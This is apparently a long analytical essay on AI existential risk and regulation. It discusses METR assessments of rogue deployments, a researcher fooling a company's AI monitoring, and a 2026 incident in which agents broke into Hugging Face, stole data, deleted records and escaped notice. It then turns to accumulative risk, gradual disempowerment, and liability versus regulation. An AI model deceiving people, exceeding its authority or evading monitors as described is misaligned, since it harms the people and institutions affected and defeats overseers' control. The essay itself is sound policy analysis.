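The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reaches a similar judgement. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. That judgement predates the Hugging Face incident, in which agents did gather a kind of power, though apparently not for the long term.

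Whether AI is becoming too capable for people to correct is harder to judge, because AI companies hold most of the evidence. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

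The companies' human and automated supervision was far from perfect. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the role of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. METR thought the models of the time would have found this very hard. It also found good reason to expect monitoring to work, because the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, and people and software could read that reasoning. Anthropic later checked its newer monitors against the incidents. Some would have stopped every attack tested, but one type would have missed the attack by Mythos 5.

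Regulation could help most at this step. A government could require companies to monitor internal models, keep them away from outside networks and report serious incidents. Companies took part in METR's assessment voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before publication. A compulsory assessment would prevent that. It could also cover models that companies don't intend to release, which the voluntary American review would miss. The OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these.

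There is no evidence yet for the last step, in which an AI system successfully resists a serious attempt to correct it. The case for this step is an argument about what a much more capable system would do, and people who reject that argument usually do so for one of three reasons.

### Is human weakness the real danger?

Many critics think the danger comes from people. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI can threaten humanity only where people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so reducing those weaknesses would reduce the threat. Since society has good reason to reduce them anyway, they conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over.

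The incidents of 2026 give this argument considerable support. The newsletter Contraptions reports that security skeptics see the Hugging Face affair as an ordinary failure caused by an irresponsible test. OpenAI's own account describes a good deal of human error. One of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also ran these tests without turning on its monitoring or applying the protections its customers get. It later found that those protections can make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. Anthropic's incidents began when somebody mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.

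But the same mistakes would have done little damage with the models of 2023, which could not have broken into Hugging Face however carelessly people tested them. Human error and AI capability both contributed, and AI capability is growing much faster than human carefulness.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a defender of the argument can trace any failure to human weakness by going back far enough, for instance to the decision to build the system. The argument then applies to every technology and is no help in deciding what to do about AI. Finding out which weaknesses matter most may also require studying the scenarios that the argument's defenders dismiss. And some weaknesses may be impossible to fix. Even leading experts disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one group of them must be badly wrong.

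The argument gives lawmakers little reason to oppose regulation, because safety rules in aviation and medicine address human failings like unmonitored tests and ignored warnings. It does give them a reason to prefer rules about how companies behave over research on distant superintelligence if money is short.

### Would there be time to intervene?

Other critics believe that humanity would have many chances to stop before reaching disaster. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". They also discuss a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues, who argued that until the whole economy was automated, a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and so would have reason to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had led Google, asked whether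 people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. He has since come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and keep copies of itself in many places. This reply is strong, but much of its strength comes from defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Something that plans and persuades far better than any human would be hard to stop almost by definition. The definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a system, or rule out that people will first encounter weaker ones they can stop and learn from. Schmidt's answer would still have worked for the agents of early 2026, as long as somebody noticed a problem.

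People did not always notice right away. The agents took control of Hugging Face servers on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and only because agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. These agents were not trying hard to hide. OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, so companies can at least partly fix late detection.

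According to Swoboda and colleagues, the more promising checkpoint is stopping before anyone builds a dangerous system, but people would have to recognize the danger and cooperate. As an example of failure, they cite the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which no leading laboratory joined. The record is better for 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and slowed some releases after their incidents. But "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pauses came after the harm, and each company decided for itself how long to wait.

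Governments have also shown they can act quickly. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers, as NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reported. An order like this works when officials know about the problem and one company controls every copy of the model. It would not work against an open-weight model or an internal experiment that officials don't know about.

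There will probably be checkpoints, at least for a while. Whether anyone uses them depends on detecting problems and on someone having the authority to order a stop. The prospect of checkpoints is therefore a poor reason to leave AI unregulated, since rules would supply much of the detection and authority needed to use them.

### Does AI spread too slowly for a sudden catastrophe?

The most developed alternative comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and businesses to adopt those products. Each of these steps can only happen so fast, so a sudden advance in what models can do need not change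 the world suddenly. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people and organizations to remain in control. They describe this as the median outcome and don't claim certainty.

The biology trial fits their view. Models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they barely helped novices in the laboratory. Similarly, Mythos Preview improved greatly on benchmarks but less clearly at finding flaws in well-tested software.

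However, AI could cause a catastrophe before it is widely adopted. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a model, and it doesn't have to persuade customers or retrain staff. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the main model behind it had no users outside OpenAI. Slow adoption limits the damage AI can do by running hospitals or power stations badly, but it protects them much less against agents that break in from outside.

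Adoption is also uneven, and AI companies are among the fastest adopters. METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies and could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. If AI speeds up the invention of better AI, progress in the rest of the economy is a poor guide to how much time remains. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a "fast takeoff". METR's finding that agents were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgement lends some support to their view, because good AI research requires a lot of it.

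*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. A better test is whether the speed limits hold where they matter for safety. They seem to hold so far in laboratory biology, but in hacking they have weakened a great deal since the essay appeared in April 2025.

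### How far were the incidents from an existential catastrophe?

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's permission. Their report set off alarmed messages within hours, according to the newsletter Platformer. The alarm is understandable, because the agents had broken into a real company, worked together without permission and escaped their developer's notice for days, all of which was speculation a few years earlier. But the remaining steps to a takeover may be much harder than the ones they had already taken.

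Above all, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no lasting aim that set them against people. They were also badly organized and interfered with one another's work. Some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and one of them wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, for reasons that nobody has explained, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. A group of agents trying to take over would have had to survive both events.

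The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end the tests once it understood what was happening. To be beyond correction, they would have needed copies on machines that no single company could switch off, and enough money or stolen computing power to keep those copies running. Even then they would have controlled only computers. Extinction would require a physical means of killing people everywhere, such as the pathogen in the biological route, and a permanent loss of control would require holding on to power against everyone who tried to take it back. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, agents stole data, deleted records and disrupted services, and nobody is known to have died.

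IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, some of them on American government websites, which it considered less severe than the earlier ones. The disclosures led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. The missing step that AI is most likely to achieve soon is independence from its developer's computers, since METR expected that kind of robustness to increase. Outsiders might not learn of it in time. OpenAI published a detailed account of what happened in July, but Platformer notes that no law required it to.

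## Can ordinary harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. In what she calls accumulative risk, many disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar decisive risk, in which one abrupt event, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by AI agents, kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

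In a decisive scenario, the threat usually comes from one unconstrained superintelligent system that reaches into every part of the economy. In an accumulative scenario, many AI systems each disrupt only one part of society, such as a labor market or an election. None of them could destroy civilization alone, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the danger.

### How the damage would build up

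Local harms from AI are already common. To add up to an existential catastrophe, they would first have to damage institutions as well as their immediate victims. A family that the Dutch tax office wrongly accused of benefits fraud may distrust its letters for years, and if enough families do, the state will struggle to get people to cooperate in an emergency. There is little evidence for this step. The benefits scandal brought down a government, but through an inquiry, a resignation and an election, which is how a working democracy is supposed to respond.

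Next, trouble in one system has to spread to others. Kasirzadeh's examples are a small trading error that sets off automated responses across a market and a failed power station that brings down a grid. AI may strengthen such links where many organizations rely on the same model, or where one AI system acts on another's output. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which draws on research into groups of AI agents, warns that closely connected agents may amplify errors. Such cascades do happen, but they usually end. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most of them had it back within about two days.

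The next step is the shock. A robust society would get through it, but in a weakened one each failure would make the next more likely. The last step is failure to recover, without which the catastrophe would be severe but not existential. There is no direct evidence for this last step, and Kasirzadeh says less about it than about the others.

### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040, AI assistants produce propaganda tailored to each person, and convincing fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch people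 so closely that they censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

These problems make one another worse. Kasirzadeh describes how surveillance provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance. Other links are easy to imagine. People who have lost their jobs may be more receptive to propaganda, and people who are afraid to speak openly may not report abuses of their rights.

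Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse, and riots follow. Governments can't organize a recovery because people no longer believe any official source. Small faults in the AI systems behind health care and communications become serious under the strain. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

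Kasirzadeh invented the numbers, as anyone writing such a scenario would have to. A bigger problem is that the scenario fits the theory poorly. The theory holds that a modest shock can topple a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy one. It is therefore hard to say how much the years of manipulation and surveillance contributed. They would probably matter most afterwards, when people had to trust one another enough to rebuild. Kasirzadeh describes irreversible collapse as a real possibility at that point, but doesn't explain why the survivors' descendants would still not have recovered centuries later. The scenario much better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, which she also mentions, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophic risk.

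### Present AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which came out a few months before ChatGPT, makes the more modest claim that AI could already act as an existential risk factor. The term comes from Ord and means something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might survive the war itself, but the war could push governments to use or invent weapons that humanity would not survive.

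Most of their pathways end in already known dangers. Competition over AI worsens relations between powerful states, which makes nuclear war more likely and tempts governments to develop biological weapons. Social media algorithms help false claims about vaccines spread, so a future pandemic kills more people. In one pathway AI contributes more directly, by giving a repressive government the surveillance it needs to stay in power indefinitely.

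This mechanism doesn't require society to reach a breaking point, so the claim is easier to accept than Kasirzadeh's. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that permanently ruins civilization is one in a thousand this century, and rivalry over AI raises it by half. AI has then added one chance in two thousand, even if every institution is as strong as before. Nobody knows either number well, though. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suspect that tension between states is the most important factor, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they call such comparisons "speculative at best". They deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce these dangers, such as helping people respond to a pandemic, so their paper does not show that AI raises existential risk overall.

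### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future that need not include any disaster. It argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people: companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survive only if people pass them on. If AI can do all of this better and more cheaply, institutions can keep running without people and will have less reason to do what people want.

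This can happen without anyone intending it and without AI systems rebelling. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in the economy, culture and government then reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies has less to fear from angry workers and more reason to favor the companies. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may still live comfortably, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer protect even their basic interests. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that losing influence this way could end in human extinction even if engineers prevent AI systems from seeking power.

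Kasirzadeh's mechanism requires a triggering shock, preceded by harms that people can recognize as harms. Gradual disempowerment can happen without either. A company that replaces its staff with AI may treat its customers better than before, and a country could eliminate every deepfake and biased algorithm while still handing its economy over to machines. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, people may keep all their influence until a war or a pandemic destroys civilization, and AI makes that event more likely or harder to survive.

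*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment into a single pathway, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. The two overlap there, since mass unemployment could both weaken a society and deprive its people of influence. But a law that prevents one may do nothing about the other.

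### Would society fail to recover?

One objection is that Ord takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, as opposed to "any combination of events that is bad in sum", so he might not count Kasirzadeh's slow decline as existential. The objection matters little, because on Ord's own account an outcome is existential if it destroys humanity's long-term potential, and that loss is the same if it takes forty years. Ord also discusses climate change as a possible existential risk, although it results from countless small choices. And in the 2040 scenario, the night the grids failed could still count as the decisive event.

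A more serious objection to the theory is that societies have recovered from enormous disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in a few years, but Europe recovered. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and were among the world's largest economies a generation later. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global.

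This reply is partly right. A worldwide collapse would leave no undamaged country to send food and engineers the way the United States did after 1945. But COVID-19 is an odd example, because the world recovered from it, and the same connections that spread the virus helped distribute vaccines. Even so, past recoveries are weaker evidence than they seem, since nobody would be around to study a history in which humanity had failed to recover.

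Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accepts that point but objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both include feedback that makes things worse in their scenarios and leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose their jobs or their freedom tend to organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The American states' lawsuits against OpenAI are another example of pushback. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, so a collapse in one need not spread everywhere.

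I̶t is a strong objection to Kasirzadeh's theory, but less so to gradual disempowerment.

The machine breakers had little lasting effect, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed people to write scripts. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need people, and they expect AI-run security forces to contain any revolt. Resistance could also make things worse. Jedlička thinks disputes over AI may turn violent, and a violent conflict could be the shock that an accumulative collapse requires.

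Nobody has measured how much damage a society can take before it collapses permanently, and Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold to later research. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that the complexity is realistic and would help people decide what to monitor. She may be right, but a realistic theory should still rule out some outcomes. Her diagram of an accumulative decline zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries, so a country that recovers from a scandal fits the theory about as well as one that doesn't.

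### What would count as evidence?

Slower recovery would be one of the more useful signs. Ecologists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If AI is weakening societies in a similar way, those that use it heavily should take longer to get over ordinary shocks such as power cuts and disputed elections, and public trust should end up a little lower each time. If trust kept returning to its old level and failures stayed within the systems where they began, that would count against the theory.

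Even then, researchers would have to separate the effects of AI from everything else that lowers trust. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, show how hard this is even for one person. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but the chatbot may keep confirming the person's suspicions over many conversations, which a test that grades single answers would miss. If the person becomes isolated, the chatbot may have caused it, or the person may have turned to the chatbot out of loneliness. Li and colleagues don't assume that long use is harmful, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly made people less lonely.

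*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides early measurements of how often real chatbot conversations could disempower users. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had this potential, the highest rate for any subject. The risk was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Actual disempowerment was less common than the potential for it. These figures concern individual users, so they don't show that humanity is losing influence over its institutions, but repeating the study over several years could reveal a trend.

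The economic evidence is also preliminary. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 international review found it too soon to judge definitively how AI affects employment, although junior jobs in fields like writing and translation seemed most at risk. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy and of public decision-making depends on AI instead of people, but they don't know what level would be dangerous. A more practical test would be whether people can still take back a task they have handed to AI. A hospital that uses AI for scheduling would pass if it could return to human scheduling for a week, which it couldn't do if it had dismissed everyone who knew how.

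### What this means for regulation

If ordinary harms do accumulate, failing to regulate them also weakens protection against catastrophe. A law against faked videos of public officials would protect the officials and also make people more likely to believe a genuine warning during a blackout. Liability tends not to secure the second benefit, because someone whose face appears in a fake can sue over their own injury, but nobody can easily sue over a slight loss of trust among millions of people. The company responsible would therefore pay for only part of the damage.

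This reasoning doesn't apply to every harm, and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim it does. A biased résumé filter is unfair to the applicants it rejects, which is reason enough to forbid it, but it probably has little effect on how a country copes with a blackout. The argument is strongest for harms to power grids, elections, public information and the agencies people depend on in an emergency.

Kasirzadeh wants regulators in each sector to look for accumulating harms and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would separately oversee the most advanced AI. Testing frontier models before release can't replace this work by sector regulators, because the models might all pass while their combined effects went unnoticed.

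Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account implies that some of the best protection lies outside AI law. If AI makes biological weapons more likely by worsening relations between states, a stronger ban on those weapons would reduce the danger however AI develops. They cite Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

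Rules on ordinary harms would do least against gradual disempowerment, because an economy can come to rely on AI instead of people without anyone breaking those rules. Existing law may even speed up the shift. An employer has to pay payroll taxes and meet minimum wage and safety rules for a human worker, but not for an AI system that does the same job. Kulveit and colleagues count this difference among the pressures to replace people. They consider direct limits on AI's influence, such as requiring a person to make certain decisions, but regard them as stopgaps. A country that adopted such limits could lose business to countries that did not.

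## When does a missing rule risk permanent loss instead of repairable harm?

Many safety rules came only after a disaster. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, it legally carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Two years later, governments agreed on a treaty that required a place for everyone. People die before rules are made this way, but the approach can work if people survive the disaster, find out what caused it and are still able to prevent the next one.

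With some technologies they might not get that chance. Six conditions help to identify them:

- Nobody can undo the harm.
- The harm strikes everywhere at once.
- Small failures give no useful warning of the large one.
- Whoever is responsible could not pay for the damage.
- Careful developers lose out to careless ones.
- Very few people, companies or governments are enough to cause it.

Humanity suffers a permanent loss only if nobody can undo the harm and no part of the world escapes it. A loss of control that took ten years would still qualify if it left no unaffected country able to help the others. Warnings, payment, competition and the number of actors affect whether anyone would prevent the loss without a rule, not whether it would be permanent.

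### Why small risks of ruin add up

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes ordinary harm from ruin, a loss that allows no recovery. It uses the example of a gambler, who can win back half a fortune but has to stop playing after losing all of it.

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of permanently destroying civilization. The chance of surviving fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of ruin. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 63%.

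Suppose instead the 1% is the yearly chance of an accident that costs a country a tenth of one year's income. Over fifty years, the expected cost is a twentieth of one year's income. Even a country that had three such accidents could rebuild after each one and change its rules after the first.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", because anyone who keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined. Eventual ruin is certain if the risk stays the same, but it may not be if the risk falls. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total chance of ruin never rises above about 18%. More than half of that risk falls in the first decade, so early precautions matter most.

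Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. The principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a danger. Separate local failures tend to average out, but in a closely connected system one failure can outweigh all the others, as in the financial crisis of 2008. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, since a reactor accident mostly harms one region, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

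They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so no benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. This is much less convincing. By the same reasoning, a benefit that lasts forever, such as the eradication of smallpox, would be infinite too. Going without a technology can also risk ruin, for example if the technology would have stopped a pandemic. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that completely stopping technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. If every option has an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't help anyone choose. Economists who model how long to delay a dangerous technology generally avoid this problem by treating extinction as a very large but finite loss.

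Taleb and colleagues could reply that they mean only "genuine" risks and that some dangers are small enough to ignore. But someone would then have to decide which risks are genuine, and much of the disagreement about AI is over that question. No global disaster has followed from genetically modified crops since 2014. Taleb and colleagues would not accept this as evidence of safety, because in a ruin problem the evidence of danger comes too late. They are right that a good record can't prove safety, but a government that gave it no weight would never know when to relax a rule. Still, the chance of ruin grows with repeated exposure, which is a good reason for caution even if the harm isn't infinite.

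### When the responsible party cannot pay

Governments often rely on liability to keep companies careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

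A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the problem mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, society is best off when the company minimizes *x* + *p(x)* × *h*. But the company can lose at most its assets, *y*, and victims sue only with probability *q*. A company that cares only about money will therefore minimize *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

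A company's expected liability can be far smaller than the harm it risks. Imagine a company worth $100 billion that runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is at most $0.1 billion, even if victims are certain to sue and win. A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk would leave society $9 billion better off on average, but the company would be at least $0.9 billion worse off for adopting it.

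Large companies have this problem too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the damage occurs, a developer with less than $1 trillion goes bankrupt either way. If it must pay however careful it was, it has no financial reason to avoid the more dangerous release, which may also be more profitable. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence rules, under which a developer that took reasonable care doesn't have to pay, because extra care then gives it some chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

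Regulation has its own weakness because officials usually know less than the companies they regulate. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't distinguish one company from another and has to set a single standard for all of them, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Using liability and regulation together is usually best, but if companies can pay for only a tiny part of the harm, liability may add nothing to a well-chosen standard. Shavell later pointed out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that officials have to check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, which makes regulation more expensive to enforce than negligence liability. That saving is worth little if the first accident leaves no chance to recover.

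The basic model is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that each company knows how dangerous its own activity is and that the regulator at least knows the average danger across companies. With a new kind of AI system, perhaps nobody knows either. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing dangers, since victims could later use the results in court. Compulsory independent tests would help uncover these dangers, even before officials know what safety standard to set.

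Lawsuits can also discourage people who are trying to reduce a risk. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a law review note on climate change, points out that the US Forest Service is easier to sue over a fire it starts deliberately to clear dead wood than over most of its decisions in fighting wildfires. Without those smaller fires, dead wood builds up and fuels larger ones.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits keeps companies from doing useful things. A safety standard set in advance can therefore encourage innovation if meeting it reduces or removes a company's liability. Such a standard could suit AI developers, but if it turned out to be too weak, victims might have nobody to sue.

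### Can near misses make companies pay in advance?

The law professor Gabriel Weil believes courts can still make liability work for catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that have the same causes as a possible catastrophe. Companies would thus pay for the catastrophic risk while they still existed and had money.

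Suppose the company's model in the example above also has a 1-in-5 chance of causing a small accident of the right kind. A punitive award of about $50 billion would then give the company an expected cost of $10 billion, which matches the expected harm. The company could just about pay that award. But if such accidents had only a 1-in-100 chance, the award would have to be about $1 trillion, ten times what the company is worth. The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

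Weil accepts this limit. *The limits of liability* (2024) concedes that the method would not reduce risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, and that liability is a weak tool against governments and against foreign developers with few assets in the victims' country. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes the proposal, Weil also acknowledged that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents without doing much to reduce the large risk.

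Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these risks well, and thinks companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety work. Trout would have developers pay the government a compulsory fee before each large training run, based on how dangerous experts think the run is. Even the government could not compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, but the fee would still encourage care because companies would pay it whether or not anything went wrong. To do so, the fee would have to reflect the actual danger. American nuclear operators used to pay the government a similar fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not lower it.

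### How many people would it take?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed whatever governments did.

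According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society becomes far better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating between countries. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Such an event would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

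The number of people able to cause a disaster matters because a few people would be willing to cause one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. He suggests that finding half of them might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10%, because the remaining half would be far more than enough to cause a disaster with a powerful enough weapon.

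Competition can produce the same result even if no one wants destruction. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had left a 1% chance of ignition and ten more years of study could have resolved the doubt. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. American scientists did get a later calculation wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million tons because they had overlooked part of the reaction.

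Bostrom's most general remedy is stronger global governance and surveillance close enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and estimates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He says little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. A very serious one is that a government with that much power might never lose it, and permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe.

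In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor because engineers build new technologies step by step from existing ones, so experts could map the dangerous areas in advance and avoid them. Ćirković also suspects that intrusive surveillance would radicalize people and increase the number who want to destroy civilization. The main illustration is a character in a novel, so this remains a conjecture, though not a far-fetched one. The point about mapping is stronger, and Bostrom partly accepts it, since he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But general-purpose AI is unusually hard to map because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

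Governments can also take smaller steps. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. These measures would protect against only some inventions, but they wouldn't require anyone to wear a camera.

### Leaded petrol and the Asilomar meeting

In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run more smoothly. In 1924 the compound killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery and made dozens of others ill. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Leaded petrol then spread around the world. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

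Several of the six conditions held for leaded gasoline. Lead permanently damages children's brains. The deaths in 1924 showed the danger of heavy doses at work, but they revealed little about how small doses from exhaust would affect children. A refiner that gave up lead on its own would have had to sell worse fuel or pay more to make it. Hardly any family could have proved which company harmed their child, so in Shavell's terms the probability of a lawsuit was close to zero.

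But leaded petrol did its damage gradually, through hundreds of millions of vehicles, and any country could stop using it without waiting for the rest. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The damage to individuals was permanent and the total was immense, but society recovered. The six conditions are therefore a poor guide to how much suffering a missing rule will cause.

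Recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, had nearly the opposite history. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments.

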